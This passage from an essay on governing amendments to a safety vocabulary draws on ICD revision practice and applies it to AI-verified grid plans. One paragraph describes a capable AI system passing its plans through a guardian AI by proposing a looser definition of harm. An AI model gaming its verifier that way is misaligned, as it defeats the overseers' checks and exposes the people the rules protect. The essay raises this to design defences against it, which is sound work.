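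The ICD comes close to combining **a right to propose terms with a duty to answer**. Anyone who creates an account on WHO's maintenance platform can write proposals and comments. The United States has its own clinical version of the tenth revision, and CDC's *ICD-10-CM Proposal Submission Guidance* invites the public to submit proposals. A committee discusses them at public meetings, and the health department makes the final decisions later, as CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee* explains.

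Openness creates a lot of work. *Health Classifications Update #7* (2025), from the Australian health statistics agency AIHW, reports that WHO's committee considered 385 proposals to change ICD-11 in 2024 and accepted more than 150, about double the number in previous years. To cope, the committee was adding a second co-chair on its classification side and revising its procedures. If each proposal took ten hours to assess and answer, 385 would occupy more than two full-time staff for a year.

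The right can also be much more useful to some people than to others. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Proposal Process* asks for no more than two pages, including a clinical justification, and says that proposers will hear if their proposal is accepted for presentation. A specialist can write those two pages in a morning. The opponents of "old age" had professional associations, a media campaign and a meeting with the committee. A family with one ventilator has none of these, so somebody on the operator's staff should have the job of turning reported harms into proposals. A duty to answer should also cover refusals and require a reason, a name and a deadline. Even then, the operator can meet this duty by sending everyone the same generic reply, unless proposers can appeal to someone outside the operator's organization.

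A council that could adopt only two of these might start with the reporting channel and the duty to answer. The channel brings in reports of harms that nobody inside has thought of, and the duty requires the operator to respond to them.

### The case for leaving the vocabulary alone

Every change to the vocabulary makes it harder to compare one year with the next. *Comparability Ratio*, a note on American death statistics, measures the effect of an ICD revision by comparing the number of deaths assigned to a cause under the new and old rules. For most causes in its table, the ratio is close to 1. For influenza and pneumonia it is 0.6982, so about 698 deaths are attributed to these diseases under the new rules for every 1,000 under the old ones. Anyone unaware of the change would have seen an apparent 30 per cent fall in deaths from these diseases. Similarly, a grid operator that redefined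 "outage" could report fewer outages even if service had not improved.

The people who revise the ICD have therefore been cautious. According to the preface to the fifth revision, of 1938, they gave up many possible improvements so that statistics would stay comparable and clerks could keep their habits. Stanfill (2023), in a presentation to American health-data advisers, says the ICD now has minor updates every year and major ones every five years for the sake of continuity. Users also need time to prepare, and Australian training providers told AIHW they would want 12 to 18 months for ICD-11.

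A team can reduce the loss by using both vocabularies for a while. For one winter, the verifier would check each plan under both the old and new terms, and staff would review every plan where the verdicts differed. This roughly doubles the checking, but it shows the effects of the change before anyone depends on the new terms.

Existing proofs are another reason to keep the vocabulary stable, though a weaker one than engineers may think. If a designer adds a term, and the new model, ignoring that term, allows no course of events that the old model ruled out, then every proof that something never happens is still valid. Only guarantees that something remains possible, such as restoring supply, need a new proof, because the new model may rule out the events they relied on. Deleting or redefining a term is much more disruptive, because any proof that mentions it may fail.

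WHO set a similar limit on changes to ICD-11. *A round up of updates on ICD-11*, from the independent site Dx Revision Watch, quotes WHO's February 2020 announcement that the codes were frozen. People could still propose synonyms, index entries and better descriptions, but not changes that would alter a code. The dispute over "old age" ended with a change that fit this limit, a new title for the existing code MG2A.

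### Adding a term and removing one

If the vocabulary is easy to amend, a temporary majority in a bad winter can redefine a two-hour cut as harmless. A capable AI system could do the same with less effort. The Open Agency Architecture has AI systems draft the ontology, and a system whose plans must pass the guardian AI would benefit from a looser definition of harm. It might find that the easiest way to get a plan passed is to suggest a small correction to the wording. That system should have no right to propose changes, and no AI system should translate old values into a new ontology by itself, the way de Blanc's agent does.

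If the vocabulary is hard to amend, the first designers' choices stay in place by default. For example, if a panel of 12 needs nine votes for any change, four members can keep the two-number model forever, even though the engineer who chose it needed no votes.

Different thresholds for adding and removing terms avoid much of this. Three votes out of 12 might be enough to add a term, since any rule that uses it would still go through the ordinary procedure. Removing a term might need nine votes on each of two occasions, some months apart, because removal can destroy every rule that uses the term, including rules the panel never discussed. The second vote mainly protects against a temporary majority.

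People may also object to a removal only after it happens. After WHO dropped "old age", the longevity researcher David Sinclair and four colleagues published a rebuttal, according to *Debate Rages on the Inclusion of Old Age in the ICD-11*. They argued that the ICD should include advanced pathological ageing, and that the original code was never meant to treat a person's age in years as a disease. The removal had rid one group of a term that misdescribed it, but it also took away a term that another group wanted for its research. A second vote gives people like Sinclair time to make their case.

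Low thresholds for additions also cause problems, because every added variable can multiply the states a verifier has to consider. A panel could set a yearly limit on the extra computation and let members choose which additions to make within that limit.

Some additions have the same effect as removals. Suppose a councillor gets three votes for the term "planned interruption", meaning any cut that the operator announces a day ahead. The operator then asks to clarify the four-hour rule so that it covers only unplanned interruptions. If the request is granted, the rule allows a ten-hour cut with a day's notice, even though nobody has deleted a word.

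The panel should therefore classify an amendment by its effects. Before the vote, the verifier can search for a plan that the old specification blocks and the new one permits. If it finds one, or can't rule one out, the amendment needs the nine votes. For the clarified four-hour rule, it would find the ten-hour cut almost immediately. Tightening a rule would need fewer votes, though not as few as adding a term. Stricter limits, like worst-case rules, can leave the region relying on the automatic switches, so before tightening a rule the panel should check how many of last winter's plans would have failed under the new version.

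Nine votes is too much protection for terms that no panel ever approved. The original vocabulary could start with a lower threshold, say seven votes to replace any part of it, and a term would get the higher threshold only after nine members had voted to keep it. The engineer's *n* and *s* would probably get those nine votes easily, since everybody needs to know how many megawatts are off, but her decision to record nothing else would not.
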